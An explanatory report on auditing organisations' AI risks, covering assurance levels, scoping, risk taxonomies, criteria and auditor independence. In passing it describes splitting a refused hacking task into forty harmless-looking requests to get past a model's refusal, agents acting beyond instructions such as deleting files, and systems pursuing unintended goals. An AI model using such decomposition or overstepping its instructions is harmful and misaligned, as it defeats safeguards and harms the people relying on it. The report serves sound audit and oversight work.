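# Methods for auditing organisations' risks from AI systems

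## What an AI risk audit is

An AI risk audit is a structured check of an organisation's AI systems and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The organisation may build AI systems or only use them. Customers, regulators, insurers and the public have an interest in whether it controls the harm those systems could do. They can rarely inspect the organisation themselves, so they rely on an auditor with access to it.

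*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case. A public agency with more than a thousand employees was testing a tool to help it allocate housing assistance, and outside researchers from Carnegie Mellon University assessed how well the agency had designed and managed it. They interviewed seven people: three who had each worked on the tool's design, development and deployment, one leader, and three end-users. None of the seven had the role of representing people who need housing, although the researchers' framework lists affected communities among the groups that matter.

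### The parts of an audit

The agency is the auditee here, and the researchers are the auditors. They judge what they find against a standard, called the audit criteria, which they take from a maturity matrix. This is a table that describes what each practice looks like at each grade, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One row covers whether a system fits the way the organisation already works, and a team that never considered how staff do the job today gets the lowest grade. The evidence is the interviews and any data, source code, models and documentation the auditors can collect.

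The auditors conclude by giving the system one of four overall grades. The first three are that it follows best practice, meets only a baseline, or falls short of the baseline. The fourth records that the auditors did not get enough access to judge. Without it, auditors whom the agency had denied access to the data would have to praise or blame the system on too little evidence.

An audit also needs someone to read its result. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has an international standard for accountants who check things other than past financial accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Under this standard, a check involves at least three parties: the practitioner, the party responsible for the thing examined, and the intended users of the report. The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one. For the housing tool, the other users might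 be the agency's directors, its funders or the applicants. These groups need different things from the report, so an auditor would want to know before starting which of them will use it.

People mistake several related activities for audits. A model evaluation measures how one AI system behaves, such as how often a housing tool ranks a family in urgent need below a family in less need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation and verification, the checking of a specific claim, as parts of an audit. A tool could pass every test of its rankings even if nobody at the agency was responsible for noticing if they got worse. Most existing methods would miss this gap in responsibility. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible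 AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system.

An organisation usually carries out an impact assessment itself, to anticipate how a system might affect people. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes impact assessments from audits by their output. An impact assessment can end in an open-ended list of risks in order of priority, whereas an external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that its readers can act on. An auditor can also use the organisation's impact assessment as evidence and check whether anyone acted on it.

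Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing large language models* that a certificate requires a standard fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the certifying process. An audit may provide the basis for a certificate, but many audits list weaknesses without leading to one.

People use the word "audit" loosely. Davis and colleagues take three conditions for an audit from aerospace: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the requirement, so that a fault in a whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They report that work called an "AI audit" often lacks such conditions, including independence. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a field scan that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near AI auditing, concludes that outsiders can hardly verify a company's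 claim that its product has been audited. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know who did the audit, what criteria they used, and what access they had.

### Who carries it out

Audits are usually divided into three types according to who conducts them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a first-party or internal audit as one conducted by the organisation that developed the system, a second-party audit as one conducted by a contractor such as a consulting firm, and a third-party audit as one conducted by an independent body with no contract with the developer.

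Each type of audit has a drawback. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, but they work for the same organisation as the people they check, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the researchers behind the field scan, told Marketplace in *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while the third-party auditors who do publish have the least access to the system.

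Much of the recent work on audit methods aims to avoid that trade-off by giving outsiders the access that insiders have, and this has stretched the meaning of "third party". Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent even if the auditee pays the fee, provided there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing. They class an outside contractor without those safeguards as internal. Kim and colleagues define a third party as somebody external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes an auditor from another department of the same agency, though the rest of their paper is clearly about outsiders. The useful test is whether the auditor has a stake in the result. A consultancy that hopes to sell the agency its next software project has such a stake, even if its contract calls it a third party.

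### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives its readers, and accountants distinguish two levels of it, reasonable and limited. The levels differ in how much engagement risk the auditor accepts, which is IAASB's term for the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level and then states an opinion directly, for example that an agency has complied with a given law in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion as a double negative, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the agency has not complied.

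A limited-assurance conclusion is much weaker than a reasonable-assurance one, though a hurried reader may take both to mean that the auditor found no problems. IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. A limited-assurance report therefore ordinarily describes the auditor's procedures in more detail, because readers cannot weigh the conclusion without them. If an auditor accepts a reasonable-assurance engagement and then cannot get the evidence, IAASB does not allow a downgrade to limited assurance for that reason.

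Technology law already uses these terms. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, requires yearly independent audits that assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether platforms comply. For the most advanced AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

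### A dispute over words

Kim and colleagues define an audit as a check that examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply, so they would not call the housing exercise an audit. They reserve "assurance" for a check that examines the process as well as the outcomes, continues through the system's whole life, and works with staff to fix problems. An audit is one large component of assurance. They draw on business accounting for the distinction, and they make it partly because they think "audit" sounds punitive and backward-looking. Citing Birhane and colleagues, they also argue that a narrow focus on model outputs is one reason AI audits have seldom held anybody to account.

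Others use "audit" for all of this, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity, which can be an organisation, a process or a model, and communicating the results. Brundage and colleagues include continuous monitoring in their audits. Lam and colleagues combine the two terms in "assurance audits".

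Usage in accountancy only partly supports Kim and colleagues. The IAASB treats assurance as the broader category and the audit of financial statements as one kind, but that audit differs from other assurance in its subject matter, past accounts, rather than in its timing or tone. The IAASB also separates consulting from assurance, and an assessor who works continuously with a team to improve its system is doing something at least close to consulting.

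The choice of word makes little substantive difference, since both camps want auditors to look at process and outcomes together. The wider usage is less confusing. In it, an audit is a check made at any stage, and assurance is the confidence that the check gives. A more important problem is that an auditor who helps to fix a system will later have to judge their own advice.

### Two early procedures

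Around 2020, the best-known audits of AI came from journalists and academics who tested products already on the market, often after the harm had happened. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google staff, sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own products before launch. The procedure borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance. The paper works through two hypothetical projects at an invented consultancy: a tool to screen reports for child abuse, and a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

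The procedure starts with scoping, in which the auditors clarify what the product is for, write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and confirm which principles the company has promised to follow. Those principles serve as the audit criteria because no general standard existed in 2020. In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the abuse-screening tool, this early analysis shows that a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could result in a child's death.

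The auditors then collect artefacts, which are the documents the team should have produced during development. These include model cards, which describe a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and datasheets, which describe where data came from. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that nearly 78 per cent of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the team to do so.

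The auditors then test the system, using the analysis of failure modes to choose what to test first. They feed it inputs chosen to make it fail, and they rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers, and write the summary report. The company might go ahead with the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and switching off the automatic trigger by default. It might delay or cancel the abuse-screening tool.

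Raji and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their procedure. Internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and the procedure does not set how unequal a model's error rates may be before the auditors should object. Both examples are also hypothetical, so they show how the steps fit together but not whether they catch real problems.

Auditors can't follow a large language model from idea to launch as a single product, because one company trains the model and thousands of others adapt it. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues responded to this problem by dividing the work into three audits, all done by outsiders who cooperate with the company.

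| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the model's provider manages development, quality and responsibility | Staff, premises, internal documents, training data | The provider's management; selected parts go to enforcement authorities and to developers who build on the model |
| Model | Performance, robustness, leakage of training data and truthfulness, before release | The model's parameters and training data | The provider's engineers and developers who build on the model |
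| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, and how it affects people before and after launch | Often only inputs, outputs and public documentation | The public, at least in summary |

The results of each kind of audit are supposed to inform the others. For example, a model audit might find that a model is unreliable on medical questions. The auditor of a health chatbot built on that model would then check whether the chatbot's makers took this into account. Logs from the chatbot would go back to the model's provider, and auditors would check whether anyone had read them during the provider's next governance audit.

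Mökander and colleagues also separated compliance audits, which compare an organisation with set rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended searches for what could go wrong. They argued that compliance audits alone could not give adequate assurance for language models, partly because the rules did not yet exist. That reason is weaker now that there are rules such as the EU AI Act, its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and state laws in California and New York, all cited by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026. Their other reason still holds, which is that rules written for particular sectors will not cover every use of a model that people can adapt to almost any task. Their scheme does not specify who should do the auditing.

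### Developers and deployers

An auditor's job depends on where the organisation sits in this supply chain. A frontier AI developer is a company whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art, which Brundage and colleagues define as no more than one year behind it. Such a company runs many models at once, some of which it never releases. Even if its public chatbot does well in an audit, the model behind the chatbot may be easy to steal, and an internal research model with wider permissions may be unsafe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the auditor to examine the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what that hardware is used for, and how it makes decisions about safety. Much of this evidence is confidential, so the audit depends on what the company agrees to show the auditor.

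An organisation that buys or deploys AI has fewer systems to examine and less power over them. Its auditor can find out what the tool is for, how staff use it and who watches for errors, but usually cannot see how the supplier trained the model. Davis and colleagues note that such organisations may be responsible for a failure despite having little control over the underlying technology. They give the example of Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. An auditor would find that exposure by asking what happens to the service if the supplier withdraws, not by testing Claude's answers.

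Brundage and colleagues leave deployers out of their scheme, but say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the model it builds on has also been audited. Mökander and colleagues ask for less, since they think an application auditor can often work from outputs and public documents. The two positions are fairly compatible. An auditor can establish from outputs how a housing tool treats this year's applicants, but only an audit of the supplier can establish whether the supplier would notice a dangerous flaw in the next version, or tell the agency about it.

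## Deciding what to examine and against which standard

Before an auditor can check whether an organisation's AI is "risky", somebody has to turn that question into claims that evidence could contradict. Suppose the housing agency told its auditor that its tool treats applicants fairly. They would first have to agree which applicants they mean, which version of the tool, and how large a difference in treatment would be too large. They might settle on the claim that, with the version staff used in March, disabled applicants waited no longer than other applicants with the same needs, which the agency's own records could disprove.

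The auditor chooses which harms to cover and which parts of the organisation to examine, then finds a standard for judging each claim. These choices need care because a company that steers its auditor towards its best-tested product can get a favourable report that is accurate but leaves out its less-tested products.

### Harms, and the parts of a company that cause them

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk for frontier AI developers, limited to harms that follow directly from what a company does or fails to do. Intentional misuse means people using a system to do harm, for example to run a cyberattack or a fraud. Unintended system behaviour includes accidents, such as a system permanently deleting important files, and systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. Information security concerns the theft of or tampering with customer data, research secrets or model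 weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). Emergent social phenomena arise from how people relate to AI, for example when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

In each category, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its practice with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues looked at how well the policies and the law cover each category.

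| Risk category | Companies' own policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

An auditor who took criteria only from the two state laws would have no standard for a chatbot that teenagers come to depend on.

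Brundage and colleagues also tested their categories on the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered everything except incidents that didn't involve a frontier system, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. This is reasonable evidence that the list fits the harms people have noticed so far, but not much evidence that it covers harms nobody reports, such as a theft of model weights that the company never discovers. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company.

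The auditor then has to decide which parts of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose three objects of study, of which models and systems are the most obvious. These include filters, standing instructions and login controls.

Computing hardware is a less obvious thing to examine. A large training run needs many chips, so records of how a company allocates its chips can reveal a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. If the company cannot account for its computing time, it may not know what its own staff are doing, or it may be hiding something.

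Governance covers who decides on a release, who responds to incidents and whether staff habitually cut corners. Examining it also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a test report deserves a closer reading if reporting a failure would have made the people who wrote it miss a launch date.

### Being right about a part and wrong about the whole

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study all three objects to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor checks one part of a company correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

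Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. A developer might have a well-controlled public chatbot and also supply a government customer with a version that has fewer guardrails. A good result for the chatbot would not show how well the other version is controlled.

Configuration drift can mislead an auditor even when the model stays the same. If an auditor tests a chatbot in May and the company lets it search the web and send emails in June, the chatbot can then do damage that was impossible in May, so the test result no longer describes the product. A result is also misleading if the auditor tests a demonstration copy with stricter filters than the version customers use.

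A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model may refuse to write a complete program for breaking into a network, but someone could build software around it that splits the job into forty harmless-looking requests and combines the answers. An auditor who tested only single requests would see forty acceptable answers. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

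The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public product with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but keep the model's weights on poorly guarded storage. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen, and they expect there are more cases that aren't publicly known.

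They say these errors are not rare, but they give no count of audits that went wrong in this way, so it is hard to know how often a narrow audit misleads readers. A company-wide audit is expensive. An auditor should either gather evidence about the whole company or limit the conclusion to the part examined. An audit of one chatbot is acceptable if the report names the version and settings and lists what would have to be true for the result to apply more widely.

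### Building a checklist for a deployer

The four categories are less useful for most organisations, which never train a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues' examples do not include discrimination or decisions that nobody can explain or appeal against, which are the problems a housing applicant is most likely to complain about. Someone auditing a deployer can instead start from a risk taxonomy, an organised list of the ways AI can cause harm.

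Dozens of AI risk taxonomies exist, and most only name the risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) is also meant to divide them into pieces of audit work. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, and they built the taxonomy from its audits of more than fifty systems. It has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Each subcategory should correspond to one piece of work, because they split a risk in two if testing it would take two different methods, and merged two risks if an auditor would always test them together.

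The auditor first picks the categories that fit the system. For a tool that screens CVs, Galdon Clavell and colleagues suggest bias and fairness, privacy, governance, and transparency. They leave out reliability, even though that category includes whether a system measures what it is supposed to measure. A CV screener could treat every group equally and still be useless at finding good employees. An auditor should therefore treat such suggestions as a starting point and write down a reason for every category they drop. A full audit typically covers ten to thirty subcategories.

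The next step is to separate each risk from its mechanisms, the concrete ways in which it shows up. Many lists put "dataset bias" (a mechanism), "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a cause) side by side. In the Eticas taxonomy, worse outcomes for a protected group are a single risk. Its mechanisms include barriers for disabled people, lower quality of service for some groups, and disadvantages that appear only when two characteristics combine, as they might for older women. Auditors can then design a test for each mechanism.

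Galdon Clavell and colleagues assess one risk, the leaking of personal data, from its mechanism through to a final grade. They test whether a model reveals personal data from earlier in a conversation to somebody else, measuring how often it gives out an email address. An early version of GPT-4 did so in 0 per cent of trials when it had seen no example of such a leak, 51 per cent after one example and 84 per cent after three. They convert those rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The grade is based on the worst result rather than the average, so the model gets an E, the lowest possible.

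Using the worst result makes sense because an average would hide how quickly the model's caution collapsed. The thresholds are less well justified. A leak rate of 60 per cent gets the top severity rating if the data came from the conversation, but 30 per cent is enough if the model memorised the data in training, because the user would not know about the exposure. That is a sensible reason to treat memorised data more strictly, but it does not explain the choice of 60 and 30, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues call a first attempt. The leak rates also come from a published benchmark rather than a client's live system. Eticas keeps its thresholds for most other risks private, so outsiders cannot predict what would earn an E or repeat the grading.

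Deployers can also draw questions from the UK government's free *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). It was written for public bodies and lists questions under nine headings, including fairness, security, and people's ability to contest a decision. One question is whether there is an incident response plan. For a stronger check, an auditor would ask for the record of the last incident and compare what staff did with the plan.

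Teams that use the toolkit score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two. The resulting scores help an auditor decide what to look at first, but a nearly certain nuisance and a rare catastrophe both score 5. An auditor who examined only risks scoring 6 or more would miss both, so severe risks need to be in scope whatever their score.

### AI agents

Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement, often using other software. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give them a separate category with two sub-groups, one for actions and tool use and one for interactions between agents. An agent with permission to delete files might interpret an instruction too broadly. A network of agents with conflicting goals might do something that none of their makers intended. Agents can also act too fast for a person to approve each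 decision.

A comparison of the taxonomy with 18 other frameworks showed only a weak match for this category in the EU AI Act and none in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Agents spread within about eighteen months, whereas laws and standards take years to write. The closest matches were mostly in documents from 2025 or later, such as a list of the ten main risks of agents by OWASP, a software security foundation. The law contains few criteria written with agents in mind, although a general duty of accuracy still binds a company that uses an agent for a high-risk purpose. An auditor who takes criteria from the Act would therefore need to add some from a list like OWASP's.

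The Eticas taxonomy is more useful for naming the risks of agents than for testing for them, because its test method is defined for five core categories that do not include agentic AI. Official bodies are also catching up on agents. In November 2026 NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that concentrates on agents. It should help an auditor ask whether an outsider could hijack an agent, but not whether the agent would misread an honest instruction.

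### What each source of criteria can test

An auditor with a checklist of questions still needs a standard for judging whether the answers are good enough. The usual sources of such standards settle different questions.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of every size and sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An auditor can use it to check whether an organisation made somebody responsible for a risk, looked for the risk, measured it and acted on it. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, so two organisations could follow the framework and accept very different error rates. The scope of an audit should also state which version of the framework it uses, because NIST is revising the text. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate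 change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) turns the framework into more specific actions for developers of general-purpose models. Its nine minimum steps include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, having people attack the model to find dangerous abilities, and revisiting all the steps before each decision to proceed. These steps make better criteria than the general framework because an auditor can ask for the threshold, the attack results and the minutes of the decision.

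One advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that organisations can be certified against it. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, it covers whether an organisation has things like an AI policy and a procedure for impact assessments, not how a model behaves when tested. A company could hold the certificate and still run a tool that discriminates. They make the same criticism of the NIST framework, which is a little harsh, because an organisation that follows it does have to evaluate its systems. They also sell the kind of testing they find missing. But they are right that neither document sets a pass mark for a model's behaviour.

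Laws carry more weight, but their wording can be too general to test. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define how to assess it, so the auditor has to propose and defend a measure and a threshold. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role. This is easier to test, because an auditor could request twenty explanations and check whether the recipients understand them. Which duties already apply depends on the country and the date.

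Regulators of a single industry can be more concrete about what they will examine. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework with sixteen components, including the permitted use of each system, the risks from suppliers, testing and internal audit. A bank's auditor should cover all of these.

An auditor can check whether a company does what it has publicly promised. These promises are the most specific source of audit criteria, and the company can hardly object to them. They work badly as the only criteria, because a company that promises very little can easily meet them.

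### How much developers promise

Frontier developers make their main promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores below come from the study's 2026 revision, in which Anthropic's score is still based on its May 2025 policy.

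One assessment scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion that its framework never mentions and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two more checked every score for consistency.

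Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The scores for audit commitments varied more, as these eight companies show.

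| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also scored 0 per cent for internal audit, bringing the total to seven of the twelve companies. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest on external audit because it commits to one every year. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so readers may want to check that score against the published reasoning. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of whether they worked. All twelve companies scored 0 per cent on whether they promise to let outside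 evaluators report independently and without suppression.

The study scores what companies wrote down rather than what they do, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a thin document. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the document of test results that it had promised in its framework. The scores also depend on which evidence is considered. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but far lower in a rating by AI Lab Watch, which also considered the companies' other safety work.

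The low scores matter to auditors mainly because they suggest that these frameworks may be poor audit criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. If a company has not set a limit, an auditor cannot check whether the company stayed within it.

Companies can also change the text. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause on its own if necessary, though it explained its reasons at length. Auditors should therefore choose a dated version at the start, compare it with earlier ones, and report any promise the company has removed. They also need at least one criterion that the company did not write.

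### A worked scope

A hypothetical British company with 200 staff sells landlords an AI assistant for their tenants. It answers messages, can book or cancel repairs, and can refund up to £50. The assistant runs on a language model that the company downloaded, trained further and now hosts on rented servers. Several landlords want an audit before they renew their contracts. After a week of interviews, the auditor proposes five claims.

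| Claim | Criterion | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never cancels a repair or pays a refund unless the tenant has confirmed it | The company's written promise to landlords | One unconfirmed action, either in the live records or in a test with the same settings and tools as the live system |
| For the same fault, tenants who write imperfect English get an "urgent" rating as often as fluent writers | Equality law, with a margin of two percentage points agreed before testing | A gap clearly larger than two points across 1,000 matched pairs of messages |
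| No tenant can get another landlord's records through the assistant | Data protection law and the contracts' confidentiality clause | A false record that the auditor planted in one landlord's account appears in a conversation under another |
| The company's register lists every model it runs | The company's AI policy | Server records or invoices that show a model missing from the register |
| At any hour, someone on duty can switch the assistant off within 15 minutes | A step on deactivating faulty systems that Barrett and colleagues include in their minimum, with the company's own time limit | An unannounced drill in which the person on duty lacks the permission, does not know how, or takes longer |

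Imperfect English matters because it often goes with a tenant's national origin. The law sets no margin for the claim about language, so the auditor fixes one before the test, which stops either side from choosing a convenient one afterwards. Searching for unlisted models protects against portfolio blindness, and requiring live settings protects against configuration drift. The auditor has to design a test for leaks between landlords, because the Eticas taxonomy lists leaks between customers as a mechanism but does not yet include a test for them.

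Testing can easily refute a claim containing "never" or "no", but it cannot prove one. If the system does not reveal a planted record in 500 conversations, the auditor can report the number of conversations and the methods they tried, but not that a leak is impossible.

The auditor also writes down what the scope leaves out. The audit does not cover how the original developer trained the model, because the company has no records of that, or whether fraudsters could pose as tenants, because the landlords check identities themselves. It also excludes emotional dependence, because the company says tenants only ask about repairs. The auditor will already be reading the live records for evidence of unconfirmed refunds, and if they show tenants confiding in the assistant at night, the auditor should ask the landlords to add a sixth claim about emotional dependence.

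## Choosing the auditor and protecting its independence

The landlords who want the repair assistant audited need an auditor who can test all five claims, can see the live records, and has no reason to prefer one answer to another. Few candidates meet all three conditions.

### The candidates

| Candidate | Skill | Access | Who pays | Usual conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the company's systems, but may lack specialists in testing AI | Potentially almost everything | The auditee, through salaries | The auditors' careers depend on the company |
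| Accounting, consulting or certification firm | Strong on procedures and records, but may have to hire or subcontract AI testers | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the auditee, through fees | The firm wants to keep the client or sell it other services |
| Specialist non-profit | Strong on advanced models, but small | Whatever the developer grants | Usually donors | Donors, staff and friends may have ties to AI companies |
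| Government institute | Can combine AI testers with security experts, but competes with companies for staff | Voluntary, unless a law gives it a right of access | Taxpayers | The government may want its AI industry to grow, or may be a customer itself |

Skilled auditors are scarce, and their work takes time. METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In autumn 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Investigating that one question took roughly half a year of one specialist's time, and an audit of a whole developer would have to answer dozens.

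If an auditor lacks some of the necessary skills, Brundage and colleagues suggest that it subcontract or form a consortium with others. The landlords could do this on a small scale. One firm could lead the audit while a security tester tries to extract one landlord's records from another's account. The landlords have little need for a non-profit that specialises in frontier models.

### Internal audit at a frontier developer

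An internal audit team is most useful for risks that arise before any outsider sees a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, names three areas that matter most when a developer uses its own AI internally: how it monitors its agents, what permissions and security controls they have, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. GovAI wants outsiders to assess these areas from inside the company, but an internal team could also check them all year round. For example, it might pick fifty agents running on the company's servers and try to find who approved each one's permissions.

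An internal audit team needs some people who can read training code and some who know how to audit. None of them should check their own former work, so if a researcher joins from the safety team, a colleague should check the tests she designed. If the team reports to the head of research, he or she can cut its budget for delaying a launch. Reporting to a committee of the board is safer, though directors also want the company to do well.

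A yearly plan suits things that change slowly, such as the security of model weights. The audit team should also check after a serious incident, or before the company gives a new model wide permissions inside its own network. For this, the audit team needs a standing right to see unreleased models, records of computing use, incident logs and the minutes of release decisions, without asking the team it is auditing. The company has good reasons to limit access to customers' private data and to legal advice, but the auditors should tell the board about every limit.

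An outside auditor can't assume that a company has an internal audit team. Seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero for their commitments on internal audit. If there is a team, the auditor can use its findings after repeating a sample of its checks.

### When the auditee pays

An auditor paid by the organisation it audits has a reason to avoid conclusions that would lose it the client. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. Anthropic funds the work directly, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude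 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a damaging finding about Anthropic's models could embarrass Accenture over its choice of supplier.

In a pooled scheme, developers would pay a levy into a common fund, which would choose and pay the auditors. No single company could then punish an auditor by withholding a fee. Developers might still jointly push for cheap audits, so someone else should set the levy. Governments could also pay for audits from taxes, but the audits would then depend on budget politics.

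Customers and insurers have a more direct interest in an accurate result, because they lose money if the auditor misses something. The landlords could split the bill for auditing the repair assistant and appoint the auditor themselves. They would have to make sure the audit also covered harm to tenants, since a landlord loses little when a tenant who writes poor English waits longer for a plumber.

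Many specialist non-profits rely on donations, which can also create a conflict of interest. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that this non-profit evaluator received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. But an evaluator this dependent on employees of two developers could suffer financially if those developers did badly. METR's stricter rule bars it from accepting donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

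Even that rule doesn't cover wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces such links and asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement in oil or tobacco. His argument is about whether outsiders have reason to trust the result, which is a fair test for an audit because its readers can't check the evidence themselves. He doesn't show that any donor changed a finding.

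### Repeat business and lenient auditors

An auditor may go easy on a company in the hope of returning next year. Even an unpaid auditor can face this pressure, because access to a frontier developer is valuable to any evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the pressure cannot be addressed by AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations.

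One way to protect an auditor's independence is to appoint it for a fixed number of years and require the company to explain publicly if it ends the arrangement early. US law also requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years, to limit how familiar accountants become with a client. AI auditing may not yet have enough experts for this kind of rotation.

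A company can also shop around for an auditor who will ask little of it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that auditors cannot compete by offering a narrower scope or a more lenient contract. Even with standard terms, a company could still choose the auditor with the most lenient record unless a third party assigned the auditors. Until a third party does, the audit report could at least list the other auditors the company approached and explain why the company did not hire them.

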